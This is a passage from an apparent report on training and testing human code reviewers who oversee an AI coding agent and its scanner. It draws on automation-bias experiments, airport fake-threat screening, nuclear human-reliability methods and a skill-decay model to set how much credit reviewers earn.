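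All the students were told to cross-check the aid because it might fail. For about half of them, it also failed to report two of the ten faults in training. In the main session, the aid dealt correctly with nine faults and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80 percent missed that fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen the aid fail in training. When the aid failed to report another fault three faults later, 22 percent of the first group and 18 percent of the second missed it. Most of the first group had apparently learned to cross-check the aid only after it failed once, despite the warning.

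The lesson did not carry over to wrong diagnoses, however. When the aid raised an alarm at the end but gave the wrong diagnosis, 74 percent of the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the reverse pattern. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not look for faults more often when the aid raised no alarm.

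The company should therefore include both kinds of failure in its exercises. In some, the scanner should fail to flag a harmful change. In others, it should flag the change but identify a harmless line as the cause, so that a reviewer who corrects only that line leaves the fault in place.

A larger experiment supports repeating these exercises. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports giving 88 students a similar task. Half saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid made a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of the 44 students who had already seen it fail followed its advice, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

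The protection from an early failure may wear off. Among students who saw five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, 6 of 22 without the early failure followed the bad advice, and none of the 22 with it did. After 20 correct diagnoses, 3 students without the early failure and 2 with it followed the bad advice. The groups are too small to establish that the effect fades, but a company whose scanner is right for months at a time shouldn't assume that the protection from one failure will last.

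These students were also newcomers working with an aid for a few hours. Still, exposure to failures reduced their mistakes without eliminating them, which fits the conclusion of the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. Of the 11 students in the larger experiment who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information they needed to reject it. A log showing that a reviewer opened the right file is therefore poor evidence that they understood it.

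### A practice plan in hours

The plan below combines the methods. It assumes the scanner saves a reviewer five minutes per change, a figure a real company would have to measure.

| Activity | Amount per reviewer | Hours per month |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided live changes, with the verdict recorded before the scanner's result appears | 20 changes a month, taking 5 extra minutes each | 1.7 |
| Simulated changes with feedback | 12 changes a month, with 20 minutes of review and 5 of feedback each | 5.0 |
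| Refresher before a planned scanner shutdown | One hour every three months | 0.3 |
| Total | | 7.0 |

Six of the 12 simulated changes are harmful, two from each class. Each reviewer would see as many harmful changes in a month as in two and a half years of live work. The scanner is on for four of the 12, two harmful and two harmless. It gives no warning about one of the harmful changes and misdiagnoses the other. Including harmless changes keeps reviewers from learning to flag everything, although they will still expect more errors than in real work.

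Someone also has to write the exercises, and if each takes two hours to prepare and check, a shared set of 12 takes 24 hours a month. For ten reviewers, the whole plan then takes 94 hours a month, about 6 percent of the team's 1,600 working hours. The simulated changes alone take each reviewer 60 hours a year, somewhat more than the five days on a simulator that European regulators expect of reactor operators.

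No experiment described here shows that 12 exercises a month is the right number. The company could start with 12, then vary the number and see whether scores on its unaided tests change. If it can't carry out the full plan, it should cut the unaided live work before the simulated changes, because live changes contain so few errors to find. It's still worth recording a verdict first on some live changes, because this guards against deference as well as providing practice.

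Seven hours a month is about 21 minutes per working day. Reviewers have only 40 minutes a day left for rereading corrected changes, and practicing during that time would use up about half of it. The company should reduce the number of changes each person reviews or take the time from their other work. Otherwise, reviewers will skip the exercises or rush them whenever a release is due.

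## Testing whether overseers can still catch errors

Exercises keep reviewers in practice, but they are a poor guide to how many errors reviewers catch at work. Half of the simulated changes in the practice plan are harmful, and reviewers will soon notice. The company needs a separate test, in which it plants errors in something close to ordinary work and counts how many the reviewers catch. Gan and Gan note that software engineers already do this with programs, planting faults in code to see whether their tests find them.

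### Running the test

1. Choose an error class from the specification, such as a lost access check, and write down what counts as an example.
2. Collect changes the reviewers have never seen, and verify independently that they are harmless.
3. Plant errors of the chosen class in some of them, and confirm that each planted error does the harm it should.
4. Give reviewers some of the changes with the scanner off and others with it on, within the usual time limit.
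5. Record the hits (harmful changes that a reviewer flags), the false alarms and the time taken.
6. Have someone who did not train the reviewers grade the answers.

Verification is easy to get wrong. If the company relies on its own scanner to confirm that changes are harmless, any error the scanner misses counts as harmless, and a reviewer who correctly flags it loses a mark. A second expert's opinion is not enough either. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, describes an American lawsuit in which citations of non-existent cases got past both the lawyer who filed them and the trial court, whose order relied on them. The company can check for a lost access check more reliably by running the program and trying to open another customer's invoice.

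Changes taken from live work need the same check. About one in a thousand is harmful, so a set of 400 unverified changes has about a one in three chance of containing a real error.

The company must also keep planted errors away from customers. It can put them in a copy of the program that nobody can release, and remove each one as soon as the reviewer has decided. The reviewer must then review the original change.

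Graders should mark answers against a key, written beforehand, that lists the faulty lines and the harm a reviewer must describe. They should not know who wrote an answer or whether the scanner was on. If a second grader marks a sample and often disagrees with the first, the key is too vague. With these steps, the company can meet ONR's demand that an assessment be as objective as possible. ONR also expects people who sign off others as competent to be competent themselves, so the graders should be developers who can follow a reviewer's explanation.

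### Scoring hits and false alarms together

A reviewer who flags every change catches 100 percent of planted errors. That reviewer would also stop all 1,998 harmless changes each month, and the company could release nothing. The sensitivity index mentioned earlier, d′, corrects for this. Its formula is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z is a percentage's position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Of the area under the curve, 90 percent lies below 1.28 and 5 percent lies below −1.645, so a reviewer with 90 percent hits and 5 percent false alarms has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.645, or 2.93. A reviewer who flags harmful and harmless changes at the same rate has a d′ of 0, however many errors they catch.

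The table compares four invented reviewers. The last column uses each reviewer's d′ to estimate how many errors they would catch if they flagged 5 percent of harmless changes.

| Reviewer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Hits at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the safety case | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 90% |
| Flags freely | 98% | 40% | 2.31 | 75% |
| Flags rarely | 80% | 1% | 3.17 | 94% |
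| Flags almost everything | 95% | 95% | 0 | 5% |

Of the four reviewers, the one who rarely flags changes has the lowest hit rate but is the best at telling harmful changes from harmless ones. This reviewer doesn't need practice at telling them apart and only needs to flag changes when less certain. The reviewer who flags freely has the highest hit rate but does need that practice.

In small tests, a perfect score has no finite z, so analysts usually add half a hit to the count and one case to the total. This turns 20 out of 20 into 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6 percent. The formula assumes that harmful and harmless changes vary equally in how suspicious they look. Gan and Gan recommend a different index when test results show that they vary unequally.

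Testing people with the scanner both off and on shows how much the people and the scanner each contribute. In Gan and Gan's model, the squares of sensitivity (d′) add up when people and a checker draw on independent evidence. In one of their illustrations, people catch 50.0 percent of errors alone and 91.1 percent with the checker, both at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The square of d′ is 2.71 for people alone and 8.96 with the checker, so the checker adds 6.25. A checker of that strength, working alone at the same false-alarm rate, would catch about 80 percent of errors.

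If the software company's scanner catches 80 percent of errors alone and reviewers using it also catch 80 percent, the reviewers are adding nothing, perhaps because they approve whatever it passes. (The squares add up exactly only if the checker gives a graded score rather than a pass or fail.) Scoring the scanner alone on new cases from current work also helps because a fall in its d′ may reveal that it is failing before anyone declares an outage.

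### How many errors to plant

If reviewers catch 90 percent of errors, their chance of catching 29 in a row is 0.9 to the 29th power, or 4.7 percent. At any lower catch rate, the chance is smaller. Catching all 29 planted errors in a test therefore supports a catch rate of at least 90 percent with 95 percent confidence. Supporting a higher catch rate or allowing for misses requires more planted errors.

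| Catch rate to support | Errors needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A small test leaves a team's true catch rate uncertain. A team that catches 18 of 20 errors scores 90 percent, but we can only be 95 percent confident that its true catch rate is at least about 72 percent.

A test that allows no misses also fails many good teams. A team that catches 95 percent of errors has only a 23 percent chance of catching 29 in a row, and one that catches 98 percent has a 56 percent chance. If the company plants 61 errors and allows two misses, the team that catches 98 percent passes about 88 percent of the time. Passing the larger test is equally strong evidence that a team catches at least 90 percent of errors, but the test is much fairer to reviewers who are comfortably above that rate.

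At two harmful changes a month, ordinary work would take more than 14 months to produce 29 errors. The specification applies its standard separately to each of three classes, so the company needs 87 errors, which would take over three and a half years.

The planted errors must differ from one another as well. If all ten reviewers read the same 29 changes, the company has 290 verdicts but only 29 examples of what can go wrong. If those 29 happen to be easy, the extra verdicts don't show whether reviewers can catch harder errors.

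### What an airport learned from a million fake threats

Airports have tested screeners with fake threats during live work for years. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added a fake threat. If so, the screener examines the bag again with the fake image removed.

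*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The threat image projection system added them to 2.9 percent of bags. The study is unusual because it measured validity and reliability, two qualities that ONR expects of an assessment but that employers often have to judge without measurements.

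The airport also sent people through its checkpoints with real prohibited items, so it could check whether scores predicted performance on the real job. In 1,184 of these covert tests, screeners found 79 percent of the items. A hit rate on fake threats one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50 percent higher odds of finding the real item.

However, screeners caught a larger share of the fake threats than of the real items. Buser and colleagues warn that someone who catches 90 percent of fake threats should not be expected to catch 90 percent of real ones. Scores on planted errors therefore seem better for comparing people, or tracking them over time, than for estimating how many real errors they catch. This is a problem for the software company, because its safety case needs that estimate.

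Buser and colleagues express reliability as the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects ability rather than luck. They cite a minimum of 0.7 for a first indication, and at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. Over the four years, a screener had to see on average 125 fake threats for the scores to reach 0.7 and 214 to reach 0.8. The average screener saw 345 every half-year, so the airport could usually reach both levels.

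As scores rose, the number of fake threats needed to reach 0.7 grew from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last, because when nearly everyone catches nearly everything, there are few misses by which to distinguish screeners. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images once the average hit rate approaches 90 percent. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, had already recommended pooling results and using a large library of threats that represents what screeners must find.

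The airport's scheme did not measure false alarms, which is a serious gap. The system counted only how many bags screeners rejected, and many of those bags broke only the limit on liquids. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate d′ or rule out that some screeners scored well by rejecting a lot of bags.

Breast screening uses another design, the test set, in which every reader marks the same old mammograms, whose outcomes are known. Every reader gets equally difficult cases, and the organisers can measure false alarms because they know which images are normal. Its weakness is that readers know they are taking a test. A company with ten reviewers can combine the two designs by planting errors in ordinary work and keeping a verified answer for every change it scores.

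### Judging one reviewer

The airport's figures suggest that the software company cannot rank its reviewers accurately. At 21 planted errors a year, a reviewer would take about ten years to reach 214, and their ability would change long before then.

The specification also requires reviewers to catch at least 90 percent of the errors in each class. With seven errors in each of three classes, that means catching all 21, which a reviewer whose true catch rate is exactly 90 percent would do only about one time in nine. The company should therefore apply that standard to the team's pooled results, which include enough errors for it to be useful, and test individuals only for a collapse in their catch rate.

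A cut-off of 17 out of 21 would do this fairly well:

| Reviewer's true catch rate | Chance of catching at least 17 of 21 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 95% |
| 80% | 59% |
| 50% | Less than 1% |

The cut-off passes nearly all competent reviewers and fails nearly all who have lost half their ability. It can't reliably classify reviewers in between, so anyone who scores just below 17 should take another test before the company draws conclusions. The company should also check which errors each reviewer missed, because a reviewer who passes with four misses may have missed four lost access checks.

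Pooling results can hide weak reviewers. A team average of 90 percent could come from ten reviewers who each catch 90 percent of errors, or from eight who catch all of them and two who catch half. Each change goes to only one reviewer, so an error sent to either of those two has an even chance of getting through.

### Lessons from planting errors for AI reviewers

Three studies from late 2026 planted errors to test reviewers, but the reviewers were AI systems, so their catch rates do not transfer to people. The studies do show how much a score depends on the choices of whoever plants the errors.

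One such choice is how obvious to make the planted errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on 357 errors planted in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, at levels of severity from subtle to blatant. Almost every system caught more errors as they became more blatant. The best systems caught 57 to 73 percent of the subtlest errors, while the weakest missed most of even the most blatant ones. A company could therefore raise its reviewers' scores by planting more blatant errors, even if the reviewers had not improved. It should grade the planted errors by difficulty, keep the mix of difficulties the same from one test to the next, and match that mix to past incidents as closely as possible.

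The kind of error matters too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The study did not measure false alarms, so a system that flagged everything would have scored well.

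Omissions deserve particular attention in code review because they leave no line for the reviewer to see. If an agent deletes an access check, the reviewer can see the deleted line, but not if the agent writes a new page and never adds a check. The specification puts both errors in the same class, so the company should plant both and compare reviewers' scores on each.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) comes closest to the software company's situation, because an AI model reviewed drafts that another AI had written. Some drafts contained one wrong figure, such as a number from the wrong period or with two digits swapped. The reviewer caught none of these errors when it could not look up any figures, 32 percent when it could look up one, 48 percent with three and 100 percent with nine. Each result rests on only 25 faulty drafts, but the pattern is clear enough. This is another reason to hold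 code reviewers to the 20-minute limit in tests.

### Why people do better in tests than at work

Predictable tests produce misleading scores. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes an experiment with 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator, which Casner, Geven and Williams published in 2013 as *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*. All 18 responded correctly when emergencies such as a stall or an engine failure on take-off happened the way they had practised them. When the same emergencies happened in unfamiliar ways, pilots often struggled or made critical errors. Geven attributes this to standard drills, which never let pilots practise recognising an emergency in its many forms.

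The second pilot in the simulator was working with the researchers and helped only when asked, so a real crew might have coped better. Even so, the experiment is a strong warning against relying on a perfect score in a familiar drill. In another simulator study, *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, airline pilots faced a surprise stall after being briefed on how to recover from one, and fewer than a quarter strictly followed the procedure.

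Surprise probably harms code reviewers differently from pilots. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) explains that people respond more slowly the further an event departs from what they expected, because they have to reassess the situation. A pilot may not have time to do that, but a reviewer with 20 minutes usually does. The reviewer's problem is more likely to be that nothing prompts them to reassess. The company should therefore vary how each error appears. An access check might go missing in a new page, a renamed file or a change described as only tidying up the layout.

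Planted errors can also look fake. Buser and colleagues cite research at an international airport in which screeners judged about a third of the fake threats unrealistic. In code, an odd variable name or an overly short explanation could give the error away. The company can reduce this risk by having its usual coding agent write the change before someone removes the check. It can then show a developer 20 pairs, each with one planted error and one from a real incident, and ask which error in each pair was planted. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right about 2 percent of the time, so a score that high means the planted errors need to be more realistic.

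Reviewers who know they are being tested will take extra care. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention. An announced test can't measure this fatigue because it interrupts it. The timing of a test also matters. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload began to miss more fake threats after ten minutes, and their detection kept falling as the shift went on. Planting errors throughout the working day would capture this decline, which a short test on a quiet morning would miss.

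Planting hidden errors doesn't entirely remove the problem, because it makes errors more common. People are less likely to notice rare targets, as Buser and colleagues note, and airports use fake threats partly to counter this. Regular planting may therefore help reviewers catch real errors too. But the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues. If a company runs one intensive test and then stops, its result shows only how reviewers perform when they are most alert.

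Over time, people may also learn to recognise the test items without getting better at the job. The airport's average hit rate rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10 percent of its images each year. The software company should use each planted error only a few times, never give a reviewer the same error twice, and keep test errors separate from practice exercises.

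Secret testing can itself do harm, so the software company should tell reviewers that it plants errors, roughly how often, and what it does with the results. The airport's screeners knew that the system monitored them, and their scores still predicted their results on covert tests. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. The company should avoid this, because reviewers who lose money for missing errors have reason to flag anything doubtful and to warn each other about planted errors. A rising false-alarm rate would reveal excessive flagging, and giving reviewers different errors would limit the warnings.

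Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system tells them that the threat they flagged is not a fake. Similarly, a code reviewer who flags a change may have found a real error even if nobody planted one. The message telling the reviewer that nothing was planted should therefore say that the change still needs investigation.

### A year of tests for ten reviewers

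The plan below hides most of the planted errors among the 240 live changes that each reviewer already reads unaided in a year.

| Part of the test | Amount per reviewer per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors with the scanner off | 21, seven from each class | The team's catch rate in each class, and any collapse in one person's |
| Planted errors with the scanner on | 9, three from each class | What reviewers add to the scanner |
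| Harmless live changes read unaided | About 240 | False alarms |

Reviewing the 30 planted changes takes each reviewer 10 hours a year, or 100 hours across the team. If the company prepares 100 different changes and gives each to three reviewers, preparation takes another 200 hours, at two hours per change. Testing then takes 300 hours a year, or about 1.6 percent of the team's time. Measuring false alarms adds little work, because someone has to investigate every flagged change anyway.

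Across the team, the plan yields 70 scanner-off verdicts in each class. The team can miss two of the 70 and still support a catch rate of at least 90 percent for that class. If it misses seven, its observed catch rate is exactly 90 percent, but the result only supports a rate of at least about 82 percent. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the count of 70 suggests because three reviewers judge each planted error.

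## Deciding how much credit a tested overseer earns

A good test result supports the software company's claim that reviewers catch 90 percent of harmful changes, but only for the kinds of error the company planted and only at the time of the test. Skill may fade afterwards, so the company has to decide how long the result remains valid and what it can claim if the scanner fails in the meantime. Nuclear engineers have long estimated how reliably trained operators perform, and the company can use their rules of evidence but not their error rates.

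### How training changes the number in a nuclear safety case

ONR expects a link between each claim about human performance and tested competence, and that link has to hold after later changes to the safety case or the training. If the software company added a fourth error class to its claim, its reviewers would earn no credit for that class until the company had tested them on it. If a manager halved the number of practice exercises to save time, someone would have to check whether the 90 percent claim was still true.

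Human reliability analysis estimates the chance that a person will fail at a particular task. ONR's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022) sets conditions that must be met before any estimate. An employer can claim an operator's action as a safeguard only if the operator has enough time, adequate information to diagnose the fault, and suitable training. Existing plants also need written procedures that people follow. An employer can't skip the analysis on the grounds that operators will seldom need to act, because ONR considers rare tasks unfamiliar and expects more evidence for them.

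SPAR-H, a widely used method, starts with a standard error rate and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as stress, available time, and the operator's experience and training. Its 2005 manual, *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*, sets the standard rates at 1 in 100 for working out what is happening (diagnosis) and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out the response (action). The table shows how experience and training change these rates.

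| Experience and training | Diagnosis multiplier | Action multiplier | Total chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 3 | 10.3% |
| Nominal | 1 | 1 | 1.1% |
| High | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55% |

For example, an operator may have to recognise that a valve has stuck open and then close another one. With low training, the chance of failure is 0.01 × 10 for the diagnosis plus 0.001 × 3 for the action, or 10.3 percent. High training makes failure about 19 times less likely.

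These levels measure skill crudely. The manual separates low from nominal at six months of experience or training, so a reviewer who has read correct code for five years could count as nominal without ever having caught a harmful change. A careful analyst might still rate this reviewer low, because the manual also describes that level as lacking adequate practice. The basis for the multipliers is also uncertain. The manual does not fully explain where they came from, and Boring and Blackman, two researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, later traced most of them to an older method.

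The rule for missing information is a bigger problem when the method is applied to AI oversight. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, tell analysts to adjust for a factor only if they know enough to judge it and it strongly affects performance. Otherwise the factor keeps its nominal value. That is reasonable for reactor operators, whose employers must train and examine them. But it would give untested code reviewers a 1.1 percent chance of missing an error, about a ninth of the 10 percent that the company assumes. People who oversee AI should get no credit by default.

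Whaley and colleagues also warn against counting one influence twice. The company's reviewers take their tests within the 20-minute limit, so their scores already reflect its effect, and the company should not mark them down for it again.

The NRC's 2022 *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* ties the estimate more closely to how often people face a situation. It divides an action into mental steps and gives each a base error rate. The last column below combines the rates for the four steps for one person, leaving out time pressure and anything else that could make the task harder.

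| Situation | Detecting | Understanding | Deciding | Acting | Failure at any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Trained for, but infrequent | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Unfamiliar and rarely performed | 1.2% | 10% | 10% | 3.3% | 23% |
| Extremely rare, without plans or procedures | 3.3% | 30% | 30% | 35% | 69% |

The NRC's examples for the third row include noticing warning signs outside the task at hand. A reviewer faces something similar when a change described as tidying up a page also removes an access check. People fail about ten times as often in the third row as in the second. Training is not the only difference between the rows, but practice on planted errors is the company's best way to move its reviewers from the third row to the second.

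Training also has its own multiplier in IDHEAS-ECA. For control room tasks, the NRC gives analysts ready-made wording for leaving it at "no impact", which assumes that the operators are licensed and adequately trained. The credit therefore depends on the requalification programme, even though the analyst never looks at an individual's test score. For some other factors, research shows harm to performance but gives no usable error rates, so the NRC enters a placeholder multiplier of 1.1 or 1.2.

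### Claims that are too good

Multiplying people's error rates can quickly produce a very low combined rate. If five reviewers read the same change and each misses 10 percent of errors, the chance that all five miss an error appears to be 0.1 to the fifth power, or 1 in 100,000. When an employer claims a human error rate below 1 in 100,000, for one action or several combined, ONR suggests that its inspectors check whether the employer has considered safeguards that rely less on people, and how one person's error could affect the next.

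Multiplying miss rates is valid only if the reviewers fail independently. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors, but the second misses half of the errors the first missed, because they both learned the job from the same course. Together they miss 5 percent instead of 1 percent. Heavy workload or a poor safety culture can make everyone less reliable at once, so ONR expects employers to cap the total reliability they claim for people within a sequence of events. The cap also allows for unpredicted errors, which could outweigh the predicted ones once the calculated error rate becomes very small.

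The same problem arises between people and machines. If the scanner misses 20 percent of errors and reviewers working alone miss 10 percent, the two together miss 2 percent only if their misses are unrelated, and they are related when reviewers defer to the scanner. ONR asks employers to look for this over-reliance on automation. The company can avoid assuming the misses are unrelated by using the catch rate from its tests with the scanner on.

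Testing could never support a claim of 1 in 100,000 anyway. Reviewers would have to catch about 300,000 planted errors without a single miss.

### A model in which ability runs down

In the nuclear methods, an analyst rates training once for each task. Gan and Gan instead treat ability as a quantity that shrinks between rounds of practice and training, so an analyst can calculate an expiry date.

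The model measures ability by the square of d′ because the squares can be added together. Catching 90 percent of errors with a 5 percent false-alarm rate requires a squared d′ of 8.56. People without training for the task still notice some errors. Their squared d′ in the model is 0.25, enough to catch about 13 percent of errors at the same false-alarm rate. Training and practice must therefore supply the other 8.31.

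From one period to the next, ability changes as follows:

next period's ability = retention rate × this period's ability + what practice and training add

Suppose the scanner fails and the company starts retraining its reviewers that day. The training first helps four periods later, and until then the reviewers keep only 90 percent of their ability each period. If the job requires an ability of 1 and they start with exactly 1, they have 0.90 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three. They therefore fall short on three of the four decisions they face before the training helps.

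To find a sufficient starting level, work backwards from the last of those decisions. The starting ability multiplied by 0.9 three times must still be at least 1, so it must be at least 1 ÷ 0.729, or 1.372. In general:

starting ability needed = required ability ÷ (retention rate)^(delay − 1)

This is the reserve rule, and a promise to retrain people when the scanner fails does not meet it.

The required reserve is smaller if training is already under way. In this example, if a course that began earlier adds 0.2 after one period, the required starting level falls from 1.372 to about 1.15. Checking code by hand during the outage may also preserve some skill. If the outage ends before the new training takes effect, the reserve only has to last as long as the outage. The company could also avoid the problem by delaying releases until the scanner works again, or by having a second scanner that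 is good enough on its own.

Gan and Gan suggest setting the delay to the time trainees take to become competent. This is cautious, because trainees are usually somewhat useful before then.

### Why a better scanner can leave a weaker fallback

In the model's illustration, described at the start, a better checker raised detection from 86.8 to 99.3 percent while the checker worked, but lowered detection from 75.0 to 21.5 percent when the checker first failed. This happens because evidence has diminishing returns.

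The table applies the model's invented settings to people whose ability rises from 2 to 3.

| State of the checker | Errors caught at ability 2 | Errors caught at ability 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 44.2% | 56.3% | 12.0 points |
| Working, least informative | 68.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 points |
| Working, most informative | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 points |

In the model, the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time. The organisation weighs the cost of more skill against the errors it would prevent, both when the checker is working and when it isn't. With the best checker, almost all the benefit comes during outages, so the organisation invests much less in skill. It gives up routine practice before it gives up training because the first units of training cost less.

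The organisation isn't careless, and it bears all the consequences of every missed error. Over the long run, it misses 8.8 percent of errors with the best checker and 15.0 percent with the worst. During outages, however, it misses 41.3 percent with the best checker and 23.0 percent with the worst. A company could therefore truthfully report that a new scanner had reduced its missed errors while its claim about outages became false.

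Most companies bear only part of the harm, since customers suffer too. When Gan and Gan had an organisation with the middle checker bear 30 percent of the cost, it kept less than a quarter as much ability, and its detection rate at the start of an outage was 23 percent instead of 50 percent.

A simple remedy is a fixed minimum that requires people to be able to catch at least half of all errors in any outage. Organisations with the two weaker checkers already meet this minimum, so it costs them nothing. For an organisation with the best checker, it raises the combined cost of skill and errors by about 15 percent. A minimum also doesn't require forecasting how often the scanner will fail, which a company with few past outages can hardly do.

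The result assumes that human skill and the checker can substitute for each other while both are working. Some tools instead make expertise more valuable, for example by showing evidence that only an expert can interpret. The result can also reverse, with extra skill becoming more valuable as the checker improves, if the limit on false alarms is very strict (below about 2.3 percent) and people and the checker together still catch fewer than half of the errors. Even under such a limit, the original result holds if untrained people using the checker can catch at least half of the errors.

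If people and the checker tend to miss the same errors, the model's calculation would be wrong, because their evidence would no longer be independent. And if designed exercises can preserve skill using few resources, a better checker need not weaken the human fallback. The reserve rule doesn't depend on either point, because the reviewers' current skill has to last until help arrives, whatever produced it.

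### When the code reviewers' credit runs out

Suppose the company's reviewers catch 95 percent of planted errors with 5 percent false alarms. Their d′ is 3.29, which gives 10.82 when squared and 10.57 after subtracting the baseline. They need 8.31 to support the 90 percent claim. If they get no further practice, the credit lasts until their ability falls to that level:

months of credit = ln(8.31 ÷ 10.57) ÷ ln(monthly retention rate)

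The answer is about 12 months at a retention rate of 98 percent a month, and 4.7 months at 95 percent. Both rates are invented, because nobody has measured how fast code reviewers lose this ability. The table shows how each rate would affect the catch rate, with false alarms held at 5 percent.

| Months since the test | Catch rate at 98% retention | Catch rate at 95% retention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
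| 3 | 93.9% | 92.0% |
| 6 | 92.7% | 88.2% |
| 12 | 89.9% | 78.7% |

After a year at the lower retention rate, reviewers would let 0.43 harmful changes a month reach customers, more than twice the 0.2 in the safety case. A difference of only three points in monthly retention therefore determines whether a yearly test is frequent enough.

Practice can postpone the expiry date or remove it. If people retain 95 percent of their ability each month, those at 8.31 lose about 0.42 a month, so practice that adds at least that much each month would keep them at the required level. Only later tests can show whether the company's 12 monthly exercises add that much.

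If practice has lapsed, the company also can't wait until the expiry date to start retraining. Suppose retraining takes four months to help. The reserve rule subtracts one period from the delay because it counts one decision per period, but reviewers approve changes every day, so the company should allow the full four months. It would then have to begin within about eight months of the test at 98 percent retention, or within about three weeks at 95 percent.

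### How an uncertain test shortens the credit

These dates assume that the test measured the reviewers' ability exactly. A cautious company would start from the lowest ability that the result reasonably supports. The table uses a one-sided 95 percent lower limit on d′, calculated with the approximation that Gan and Gan recommend. In every row the reviewers have a 95 percent hit rate and a 5 percent false alarm rate.

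| Size of the test | Credit at 98% retention | Credit at 95% retention |
|---|---|---|
| Exact measurement | 12 months | 4.7 months |
| 1,000 errors, 2,400 harmless changes | 8 months | 3 months |
| 210 errors, 2,400 harmless changes | 4 months | 1.5 months |
| 70 errors, 2,400 harmless changes | None | None |

The third row is the company's whole yearly test with the scanner off, and the last is its yearly test for a single error class. A 95 percent score on 70 errors doesn't support a 90 percent claim even on the day of the test, which agrees with the earlier finding that the team can miss no more than two of the 70. These figures treat each verdict as independent, so they somewhat understate the uncertainty.

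The company spreads its planted errors over a year, so the average verdict is six months old by the time the results are complete. If the credit lasts only 1.5 months, the results are out of date before anyone can use them. The company would then have to plant the errors over a shorter period, which would put reviewers on their guard, or show that practice is keeping their ability steady.

The retention rate is uncertain as well. With 210 errors, the standard error of squared d′ is about 1.0. Over six months without practice, reviewers' squared d′ would fall by 1.2 at the higher retention rate and 2.8 at the lower one. The difference of 1.6 is barely larger than the uncertainty in comparing two such tests. Until the company has enough results to tell the rates apart, it should plan for the lower rate.

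A team that scored 95 percent could go longer between tests if the company claimed a catch rate below 90 percent. If the company claimed only that reviewers catch 80 percent of harmful changes, they would need an ability of 5.93. The same 210-error result would then support the claim for about 20 months at 98 percent retention and 8 months at 95 percent. The safety case would have to allow for 0.4 harmful changes a month reaching customers. If the company can accept that figure, making the lower claim is far less work than testing reviewers every few weeks.

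### Grounds for full, partial and no credit

The company should set its rules for credit before it sees the test results. Otherwise, a manager with a release to ship will be tempted to explain away a poor score.

| Credit | Grounds | What the company may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Full | In every error class, the lower limit of the scanner-off result is at least 90 percent after allowing for fading since the test; false alarms are no more than 5 percent; any retraining needed will take effect before the credit expires | Reviewers catch 90 percent of harmful changes |
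| Partial | The result supports a lower catch rate, or covers only some error classes or working conditions | The supported catch rate, for those classes and conditions only |
| None | Nobody has tested the reviewers, the result has expired, or reviewers lack the evidence, time or authority to stop an error | No risk reduction from reviewers |

If the team misses seven of 70 planted errors in each class, the result supports the 82 percent catch rate mentioned earlier. The company may then claim, on the day of the test, that 0.36 harmful changes a month reach customers, not 0.2. If the three classes are equally common and the team earns full credit for two but hasn't been tested on the third, the figure is 0.8, mostly from the untested class.

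Credit can also be partial. If a team performs well with the scanner but fails without it, the credit applies only while the scanner works. When the scanner goes down, the company has to stop releases or find another check. It can't keep using the ordinary figure, even if outages are usually short.

The company could also let reviewers flag more changes during an outage. At a 20 percent false-alarm rate, catching 90 percent of errors requires an ability of 4.26, about half the usual 8.31. A team that scored 10.57 and has 95 percent retention could in theory meet that requirement for almost 18 months. But reviewers would flag about 400 changes a month instead of 100, and someone would have to investigate them. The company should rehearse this arrangement before claiming credit for it, since people may not be able to change how cautious they are on demand.

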